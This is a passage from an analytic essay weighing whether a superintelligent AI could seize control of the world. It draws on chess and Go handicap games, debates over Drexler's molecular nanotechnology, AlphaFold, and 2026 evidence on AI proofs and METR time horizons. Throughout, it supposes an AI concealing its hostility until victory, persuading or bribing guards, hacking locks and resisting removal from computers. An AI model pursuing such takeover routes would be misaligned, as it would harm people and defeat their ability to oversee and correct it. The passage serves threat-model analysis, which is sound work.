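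Even with a large advantage, people had to play carefully. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela from a rook ahead with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with more than 90%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something. The players who won found ways to simplify the game, much as titotal had.

Some of this should carry over to a conflict with an AI. A big enough difference in skill can make up for a surprisingly large difference in resources, but not for every difference. Defenders do better when they have time to think and when their opponent has few options. The rules of chess guarantee the human's 90 minutes, but a fast AI might be able to choose when to act and leave people with very little time. Delays and physical checks of the kind Luuk recommends would help defenders, as long as the AI can't get around them.

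Chess also differs from the real world in that both players can see the whole board, neither can invent a new piece, and pieces can't change sides. titotal thinks that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would favour the more intelligent side, but that humanity's advantage in resources could also be far greater than a queen, at least at first. One of his readers objected that a clever AI wouldn't reveal the fight until it had already secured victory. The chess analogy can't help resolve that disagreement, because chess players always know that the game has started.

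The bots had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and their makers could adjust them after every loss. An AI attempting a takeover might get only one try. It could practise parts of the plan in simulations or on a small scale, but neither it nor its opponents would have been through a real attempt before.

The biggest gap in the analogy is that nobody knows how real-world disadvantages compare with missing chess pieces. An AI that depends on humans for its electricity might be missing the equivalent of a pawn or of every piece except the king. The chess results make it unreasonable to assume that any human advantage would be enough, but they can't establish premise 4.

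### How general is AI ability?

Real AI systems are relevant to this question because they may approach superintelligence gradually, and because people use their performance on known tasks to predict what they will do on new ones. Such predictions work best if systems that are better at one task tend to be better at others.

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined models' scores across many tests and found that a single common factor explained much of the variation. The next most important factor distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at working as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

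This supports the idea of general capability, but a common factor can still leave much of the variation in scores unexplained. If the scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.7, one score accounts for only 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the other. The scores may move together because a model that reasons better does everything better, or because companies train each new model on more of everything. If the second explanation is right, we should expect less improvement on tasks that nobody trained for. Nearly all the tests also take place on a computer and have answers that someone can mark quickly, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could run a laboratory for a year or keep a conspiracy secret.

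Even within a single game, a system can be far better than people and still have odd weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way through. Human players can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White. A commenter thought its developers could probably fix this if they accepted a slightly weaker program overall. The essay concludes that an AI could likewise take control of the world without being better than people at everything.

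That conclusion seems right when people can't steer the contest towards the weakness, but sometimes they can. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a program that ordinarily beats professionals. He surrounded its stones in a way that KataGo didn't detect, although most human players would have. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to look for it, and they could test KataGo as often as they liked. Humans facing a hostile superintelligence might have neither such a program nor the chance to test their opponent repeatedly.

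It is risky to count on any particular weakness lasting. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an interview about the ARC-AGI tests, points out that programs that win at chess and Go can't then learn English. The tests measure whether a system can pick up a small new skill from a few examples. A reader of Newport's September essay replied that the leading models scored no more than 2% on the third version of the test early in 2026 and had completely solved it by September. If so, a weakness that looked fundamental lasted less than a year. This is evidence that general ability is increasing, though people also work hard to improve scores on a well-known test, and a skill that nobody measures might not improve as fast.

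### From general ability to a particular feat

The general-capability argument becomes easier to assess if we split the probability of a feat into two parts:

P(success) = P(a workable route exists) × P(the system finds and completes it, if it exists).

Both probabilities depend on the resources and time available. Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that a workable route exists, and a very capable human organisation would have a 0.5 chance of finding and completing it if one exists. The organisation's overall chance is 0.15. A superintelligence with a 0.95 chance of finding and completing the route would have an overall chance of 0.285. However intelligent it became, it couldn't get above 0.3 without changing the circumstances, for example by acquiring more resources first.

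Great general ability is a good reason to give the second factor a high value. It is much weaker evidence about the first, which depends on physics, materials, people and the defences in place. In Yudkowsky's example, a better driver is more likely to find the way to the airport, but no driver can get there by car if the only bridge is down.

For breaking into computer systems, the first factor is often high. Large programs nearly always contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes let an intruder in, so a much better searcher should find more ways in. This prediction is reasonable even without knowing which flaws it will use. The first factor is extremely low for guessing a random 256-bit key, because there isn't enough energy to try the possibilities.

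Persuading any guard to open any door falls somewhere in between. A superintelligence would presumably succeed with more guards than any swindler does, but if no words would work on every guard, superhuman skill at persuasion can't find them.

The argument is more convincing for a broad goal than for a named feat. Kasparov can win a game in an enormous number of final positions, so his victory is much easier to predict than any one of them. Similarly, an AI trying to gain power wouldn't need to persuade every guard if it could bribe one, break into the lock's software or wait until someone left the door open. Showing that one of these methods would fail makes a takeover seem only slightly less likely, unless the same obstacle blocks the others too. Demanding that every possible method be demonstrated before taking the broad claim seriously is therefore unreasonable.

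A superintelligence's ability to reach a goal in many ways is not evidence that a particular way would work. Proponents who say that it could build self-copying microscopic factories within months need to show that the chemistry allows such a machine, that someone could make the first one with existing tools, and that the necessary tests would fit into that time.

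## What happened when one imagined technology, molecular nanotechnology, was examined in detail?

Self-copying microscopic factories are a good test case because people have argued about them in technical detail for four decades. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described them in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and analysed the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). His proposal, usually called molecular nanotechnology, was easy to imagine from the start. Calculations and experiments have since made parts of it look more credible and other parts less so.

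### Designing what nobody can build yet

Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, is to design and analyse a device that nobody can yet build, to show that known physics allows it. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, such a design leads only to an understanding of what future factories could make, whereas a design in standard engineering leads to a product.

Drexler's example is the rocket. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he explains that engineers in the early twentieth century couldn't build large aerospace vehicles. But they understood rocket propulsion, and they could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, so they were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit. The main calculation uses an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

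gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch / mass without fuel).

Escaping the Earth takes a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring losses. Burning hydrogen with oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 13 times as much at launch as it does when the fuel runs out. With black powder, whose exhaust moves at roughly one kilometre a second, it would have to weigh about 73,000 times as much. This rules out black powder, but not solid fuels in general. Chemists later made much better ones, and in 1961 an American rocket that burned only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. Calculations like Tsiolkovsky's are better at showing that one method could work than at ruling out the others.

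Drexler set rules for rejecting designs to keep this kind of work from turning into fantasy. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes some of them from *Nanosystems*. For example, a design fails if it breaks the second law of thermodynamics or needs a material stronger than any that accepted physical models describe. The aim is to find a lower bound on what is physically possible, so the designer chooses parts that are easy to analyse over parts that would work best. Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of electronics.

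The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of an artificial red blood cell that Robert Freitas designed in 1998. It is essentially a tiny pressure tank with walls of diamond or a similar material. Freitas calculated that the tank would withstand 100,000 atmospheres but assumed a pressure of only 1,000. At that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red blood cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work. The hundredfold safety margin allows for error in the assumed strength of diamond, but not for problems that Freitas did not consider.

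Drexler's factories would work by mechanosynthesis, in which machines hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen point. Chemists normally mix molecules in a liquid or gas, where they collide at random. Huge numbers of these machines, with computers to direct them and conveyors to supply them, would form a factory that could fit on a desk. Drexler calculated that it could make a one-kilogram object in less than three hours, and that a production system could double its own capacity in the same time. At that rate, one factory would become a thousand in little more than a day.

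### The argument with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes. The magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed their exchange of letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Smalley had argued in 2001 that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and the atoms would stick to them.

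Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, don't have them, and neither do ribosomes, which build proteins. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes only work in water. He argued that a machine that depended on them couldn't make anything unstable in water, and that living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most other key materials of modern technology. He asked Drexler to explain any way he had of doing equally precise chemistry without water.

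Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that holding molecules in the right position would cause the intended reaction and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemical groups built around the reaction site could serve some of a solvent's functions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or make something else. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together would usually cause some reaction, but rarely the intended one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

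Smalley was wrong about the fingers, and he overstated the need for water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who experiments on single atoms, later said that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis but had raised other important criticisms (IEEE Spectrum, *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*). Smalley also treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an admission that the idea couldn't work, but engineers often don't know how to build something that is physically possible.

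The length of Smalley's list still matters because a factory that can copy itself needs reliable reactions for every material in its own parts. Drexler had argued that positioning molecules would make suitable reactions reliable, but nobody had tested enough reactions to know how many were suitable.

Phoenix, who has written with Drexler, argues that scientists who can't find a specific error in the calculations should say "I don't know" and leave engineers to try the idea. That seems a fair rule for deciding whether something is physically possible, but it doesn't give an engineer much reason to expect success, since a design can have no known errors simply because nobody has tried to build it.

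### Two reviews without a verdict

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules jostle at random until they settle into a stable structure, as water molecules do when they form ice. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that self-assembly could produce materials and fairly simple devices. The council then considered the more ambitious idea of factories that build complex products with molecular precision.

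One difficulty with molecular nanotechnology is that errors accumulate. If a product takes N steps and each has an independent probability e of going wrong, the probability of a perfect product is (1 − e)^N. If one of Drexler's designs, a gear of about 3,500 atoms, took 3,500 steps to build, an error rate of one in a thousand would leave only 3% of the gears perfect, while a rate of one in a million would leave more than 99% perfect. But a machine that took a billion steps would contain about a thousand errors at the lower rate, and simple self-assembly has no way to correct them. The problem may be soluble, since cells correct many of their mistakes and Drexler planned for spare parts to take over from faulty ones, but nobody could say what error rate a real factory would achieve.

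The committee found Drexler's proposal hard to evaluate because few of its key ideas had been demonstrated. It accepted that his arguments used established science, and compared them to Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and to studies of space elevators. But it pointed out that showing a structure could exist "does not tell one how to build it". It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that the factories he proposed might eventually reach, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

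Nine years later, the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked at the subject as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Its researchers based their short review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), on interviews and earlier reports, and didn't try to check the technical arguments themselves. They found no scientific consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation of the idea. They noted that the National Research Council hadn't identified any specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, but it gave the subject only two pages in a report about other things and seemed to be criticising an earlier version of the proposal.

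The people GiveWell interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix said a version powerful enough to change society might take only a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three, including Moriarty, thought it was further away. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, doubted that anyone could get from soft, protein-like machines to the hard ones Drexler wanted.

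### From simulation to the laboratory

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky described a minimal takeover scenario in which an AI creates "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the computational physicist titotal investigated how close researchers were to building anything like this. titotal found that the phrase seemed to be Yudkowsky's invention, but that scientists had done real work on building diamond-like structures by mechanosynthesis.

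Most of that work came from the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to place a few atoms, then assemble complex structures, then run many assembly tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and have commercial factories by 2030. A plan published by the Lifeboat Foundation put the cost of the opening phase at about $5 million over five years. Its key milestone was placing carbon atoms at chosen positions on a diamond surface.

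As far as titotal could tell, everything on the collaboration's list of publications was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that carried two carbon atoms to a diamond surface and then pulled away. Releasing the atoms was the hard part, because at this scale the tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo and then break it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by glueing your hand to each brick, glueing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away, which sometimes pulls the brick off too. In the simulations, the better of two versions of the tool left the atoms behind in only one attempt out of five, and the other never did.

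A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the better tool worked every time. titotal thought this was odd, since leaving the atoms behind required more energy than pulling them away again, but didn't feel qualified to say which simulation was right. Both relied on approximations, because the exact quantum equations are far too hard to solve for so many atoms, but an experiment could have settled the question.

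Moriarty's group, the only experimental team in the collaboration, began trying to work with diamond in 2008. He told titotal that they spent ten months on it and got only a few blurred images of the surface. Diamond is so hard that when the microscope's tip lost its shape, they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without a clear image, they couldn't have told whether an atom had gone where they wanted. They switched to silicon, which was much easier to prepare, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without anyone placing a carbon atom on diamond.

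Other experiments on single atoms and molecules had gone better. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms across a metal surface at a very low temperature. In 2003 another team moved selected silicon atoms using only mechanical force. Chemists in Britain later made a molecular arm that picked up a smaller molecule, swung it to a new position and released it, though changes in the surrounding solution drove the arm. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a microscope's tip to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure. Repeatedly picking up atoms and putting them in the right place is much harder than sliding them.

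These results show that moving single atoms is a demonstrated capability. They also made success with diamond in particular seem less likely, since the work stalled on a practical problem that the simulations hadn't addressed. titotal guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Still, the collaboration had much less money than it wanted, and ten months of work by one small group is weak evidence of what thousands of people could do, and even weaker evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

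### What algae leave open

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept nearly all of this, because their argument doesn't depend on Drexler's designs. Besides algae, their existence proofs include ribosomes, which can build an enormous range of proteins given the right instructions. They argue that an engineer needs only one working design for a better ribosome, so a thousand failures wouldn't show that it was impossible, just as centuries of failed flying machines didn't show that aeroplanes were impossible.

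An existence proof is strongest when the existing system closely resembles the proposed machine. An alga is not a strong existence proof for Drexler's factory, because the two have little in common beyond making copies of themselves.

| | Alga | Drexler's proposed factory |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Living examples | Calculations |
| Time to double | Less than a day in good conditions | Less than three hours |
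| Main materials | Soft molecules in water | Stiff solids such as diamond |
| Products | More algae and the substances they make | A wide range of goods specified by a data file |
| Control | Its genes and surroundings | Computers |
| Origin | Billions of years of evolution | Nobody has built one |

Algae also show that a fast doubling time is far from enough to take over the world, because they soon run short of light or nutrients, or get eaten. To avoid all these limits, a machine would have to do something that no alga does.

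In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), Jones calls biology Drexler's most compelling argument but draws a different lesson from it. Water acts like a thick fluid on a tiny machine, passing molecules constantly shake the machine, and surfaces stick together. Cells use the shaking and stickiness to assemble their parts, while a machine with rigid gears would have to overcome them. Jones doesn't think Drexler's approach breaks any physical law, but he considers it the least likely route to advanced nanotechnology. He recommends borrowing or copying the soft machinery of cells, and says he would be very surprised if anyone could design life better adapted to the Earth than existing life.

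Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution is much easier to beat. It can only modify what already exists, and each change has to be useful immediately, so it rarely finds designs that need several changes at the same time. In vertebrate eyes, for example, the nerves lie in front of the light-detecting cells and leave a blind spot, which octopus eyes don't have. Freely rotating wheels seem to have evolved only three times, all at the scale of molecules. Cells also rely on proteins, which mostly hold their shape through forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers can choose stronger materials, and their aircraft carry ten thousand times as much weight as any bird can.

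But engineers have often beaten nature at one task by giving up others. An aircraft can't reproduce or feed itself as a bird can. It doesn't follow that engineers could beat algae at everything a self-copying machine has to do in the open air. Weak bonds also have advantages. In a reply to Yudkowsky, titotal pointed out that a machine often needs weak forces between parts that it has to join and later separate.

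*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that large robotic factories able to build more robotic factories would be just as dangerous as tiny machines, and cites an estimate that they could double in about five weeks. At that rate, one factory could become a million in twenty doublings, or about two years. A commenter on the essay thought that even a machine shop would need around five years to reproduce its own equipment, leaving out parts like electronics that it couldn't make. The commenter agrees that factories can make factory parts, but expects the process to take about fifty times as long. Large factories are also much harder to hide, so they would pose a different threat from tiny machines.

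Even a correct argument that something is possible may be little help in predicting when it will arrive. The supplement praises Richard Feynman, who calculated in 1959 that all the books in the world could fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. He knew this was possible because DNA stores information even more compactly. After more than sixty years of great progress, the densest memory cards still fall short of his estimate by a factor of about 6,000, according to the supplement's figures.

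The economist Robin Hanson made a similar criticism in a 2013 blog post, *My Critique Of Drexler*. Hanson greatly admired *Nanosystems* and thought Drexler was right about what physical law allows. But he saw no argument for Drexler's expectation that the technology would arrive suddenly, and he warned against mistaking "a clear vision with a short distance". He guessed that researchers had covered 10 to 30% of the distance in 27 years and had one to three centuries to go. (Simple extrapolation from his percentages gives about 60 to 240 years.) One reader objected that this estimate assumed humans would do the research, and that machine intelligence could speed it up.

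The same disagreement came up in the comments on titotal's article. One commenter thought it 95% likely that some material would allow a factory far more impressive than ordinary life. titotal also put the chance of a self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria above 95%, but no higher than 10% if it had to be diamond-like. They disagreed about whether superintelligent AI could build such a machine within a few years. The commenter guessed that a million superintelligences with a cooperative nation working for them would have about an even chance. titotal expected them to fail, because human laboratory staff would work at human speed and replacing them with robots would itself take years. The commenter admitted to having made up the figure and suspected that titotal had done the same.

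### The protein-folding precedent

Supporters of Yudkowsky have a good reason to distrust this kind of pessimism. In his account of how an AI could reach nanotechnology, it would first design proteins, then use them to make stronger machines. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does, so the AI would have to predict how proteins fold.

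Predicting that shape once looked hopeless to many people. If each of 100 links in a chain could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape, even in simplified models, is in the worst case at least as hard as the logic problem 3-SAT. But real proteins usually fold within seconds, and evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably.

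*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that a new kind of nanomachine would need many experiments. In reply, Yudkowsky recalled people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't solve protein folding. He had considered it the hardest step, and had argued only that an AI could choose proteins whose folding was unusually easy to predict. He wrote that the essay's reasoning would have led someone in 2008 to say that AlphaFold 2 was impossible. Another commenter remembered the same scepticism but had trouble finding good examples of it online.

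DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it entered a competition to predict structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. On a scale where 100 is perfect and about 90 is comparable to a laboratory result, its median score was 92.4. For the hardest proteins it was 87, compared with a best score of about 60 two years earlier. AlphaFold 2 was far from a superintelligence, but it did better than Yudkowsky had claimed a superintelligence would need to.

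His more modest claim about special proteins already had good support in 2008. Five years earlier, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had used a computer to design a protein with a shape unknown in nature. When the team made the protein, its structure matched the design to within about 1.2 ångströms, which showed that researchers could predict how a specially chosen protein would fold.

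Still, AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment since the 1950s, along with the sequences of many related proteins, rather than working out how proteins fold from the laws of physics. No comparable collection exists for Drexler's machines. The essay on nanobots contrasts this with electronics, where an experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every component. Without a similar catalogue of tested nanomachine parts, an AI would have to do many of the experiments itself, so experiments would again be a bottleneck.

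Critics of the comparison also point out that AlphaFold 2 made low-confidence predictions for some regions of proteins, and that knowing the shape of one protein doesn't tell you how it will behave among others. Later systems have improved on both, but designs still need testing. In 2023 Baker's laboratory reported that about 19% of the proteins it designed to attach to chosen targets did so when tested. This was a large improvement on earlier methods, and a laboratory can easily test a hundred designs to find a few that work. But a machine with many new parts needs all of them to work. If it had 50 parts and each had an independent 90% chance of working the first time, all 50 would work in only about one attempt in 200.

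One commenter replied that a superintelligence could simulate a few basic parts in great detail and then combine them, as engineers do with transistors. Another thought it would choose designs that still worked if some of its assumptions were wrong. These are good reasons to expect fewer experiments. AlphaFold 2 is also a good reason not to declare a problem hopeless just because its equations are intractable. But none of this shows that a superintelligence could succeed with almost no experiments in a field where people have collected very little data.

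### Estimating how long it would take

Claims about AI and nanotechnology often skip this last question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published in July, quotes a prediction by Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI thinks that researchers have worked hard on how capable AIs might become, but have paid little attention to how difficult each technology would be to develop. It proposes a procedure with three steps:

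1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State some assumptions about the AIs, such as how many there are, how fast they work and what equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

This is exploratory engineering with assumptions about AI added, and it would turn a vague "could" into a claim about feasibility. It also avoids some of the difficulty of predicting a mind smarter than our own. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build Drexler's factory in three years, then a billion smarter ones could too. But if the expert-level AIs would need a century, smarter ones might still find a shorter route, although we would at least know which steps they had to shorten.

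Epoch AI knows of only one public example of the whole procedure, Damon Binder's study of energy production after human-level AI arrives. Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in a matter of weeks.

Epoch AI cites two cases as evidence that exploratory engineering can succeed. Tsiolkovsky did his calculations 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke worked out about 19 years in advance that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around most of the world. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failures. One possible failure is Tsiolkovsky's 1895 idea of a tower tall enough to reach orbit, since nobody has built a space elevator more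 than 130 years later.

This procedure would be much harder to apply to nanotechnology than to solar power. People already make solar panels, so a researcher can look up how much energy, material and labour each one takes. For Drexler's factory, a researcher would need to know how many reactions work reliably and how many experiments it would take to find them, and nobody has measured either.

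## What have AI systems been shown to do, and where do the demonstrations stop?

By December 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, rewritten large programs in days and taken over simulated company networks. Nobody has reported an AI system that designed and built a new kind of microscopic machine, or that kept control of real computers for months while people tried to remove it. Takeover stories tend to need both demonstrated and undemonstrated abilities, so it matters which steps the recent results resemble.

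### Proofs and programs

The most impressive results fall far short of a takeover. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

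Alpöge published the proof in the computer-checkable language Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that it had passed several proof-checking programs. But nobody can read it in the ordinary way. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", went past 250,000 pages.

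Claude worked with an expert, Alpöge. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began the search in a simpler area of mathematics and then moved it to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude supplied a crucial idea near the end. The proof demonstrates what an expert and a model can do together, but we can't tell from it how far either would have got alone.

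Models did more of the work in two results that followed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, and a computer can find it for a 100 × 100 grid in under a million arithmetic steps. The permanent adds all the same products and subtracts none. The AI systems proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the grid, a limit that would also apply to a superintelligence.

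The other result settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

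Companies choose which successes to announce, so a list of successes doesn't give a success rate. A batch of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October is more informative, because we know roughly how many problems the model tried. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) puts the number at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 of these problems, or about 9%. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A 9% rate is very good for someone who would welcome progress on any of the problems, but poor for someone who needs a particular one solved.

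Mathematics also suits AI systems better than a takeover would. A wrong proof can be discarded with almost no consequence, and the proof checker Lean can test thousands of attempts automatically. An AI trying to deceive a bank would get slower and less reliable feedback, and one failed attempt might alert the bank.

Programming is somewhat closer to the scenarios. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by the engineer Jarred Sumner, describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines, and Claude, supervised by one engineer, finished the job in 11 days. Genewein and colleagues include it in their list of recent feats. It was an enormous amount of work, but unlike the inventor of a new machine, Claude had a working version to copy. People could settle most questions about what the new program should do by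 running both programs on the same input and comparing the results.

### From tests to ordinary work

The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a human expert takes to finish it, then fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form, the curve is

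P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human's time, h is the model's "time horizon" and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, and not how long it can run unsupervised.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a plan that allows no mistakes. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks.

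*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal's summary of the findings, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The length of task that models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

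The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for one Claude model, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For most tasks in the new set, the time a person would need is estimated rather than measured. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 or 92 hours.

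Models did worse on open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI that its own staff could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it is much harder to train them to choose a promising line of research, where the answer may take years to arrive. Still, Faisal notes that the best design was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There were too few such tasks to tell much about how fast models are improving at them.

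METR's main tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and no need to know a project's history. METR therefore compares the times people take on them to those of a new contractor, not an experienced employee.

OpenAI's published figures on its own researchers' use of AI come closer to showing what happens in ordinary work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

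In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with the real time horizons inside OpenAI and Google. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as about 16 minutes and nine minutes, respectively. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam inferred the estimated horizons from each model's scores on other benchmarks. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may choose the ones they find most awkward.

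Epoch AI avoided some of these difficulties by testing models on its own staff's work, using its staff's standards. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements may still be unusable, so this score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the jobs. In November, Kelly Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

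Some of the most important evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a key question for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that the rate of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Outsiders can't check that evidence, so the assessment is a weaker kind of demonstration than a proof anyone can download.

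### Breaking into computers

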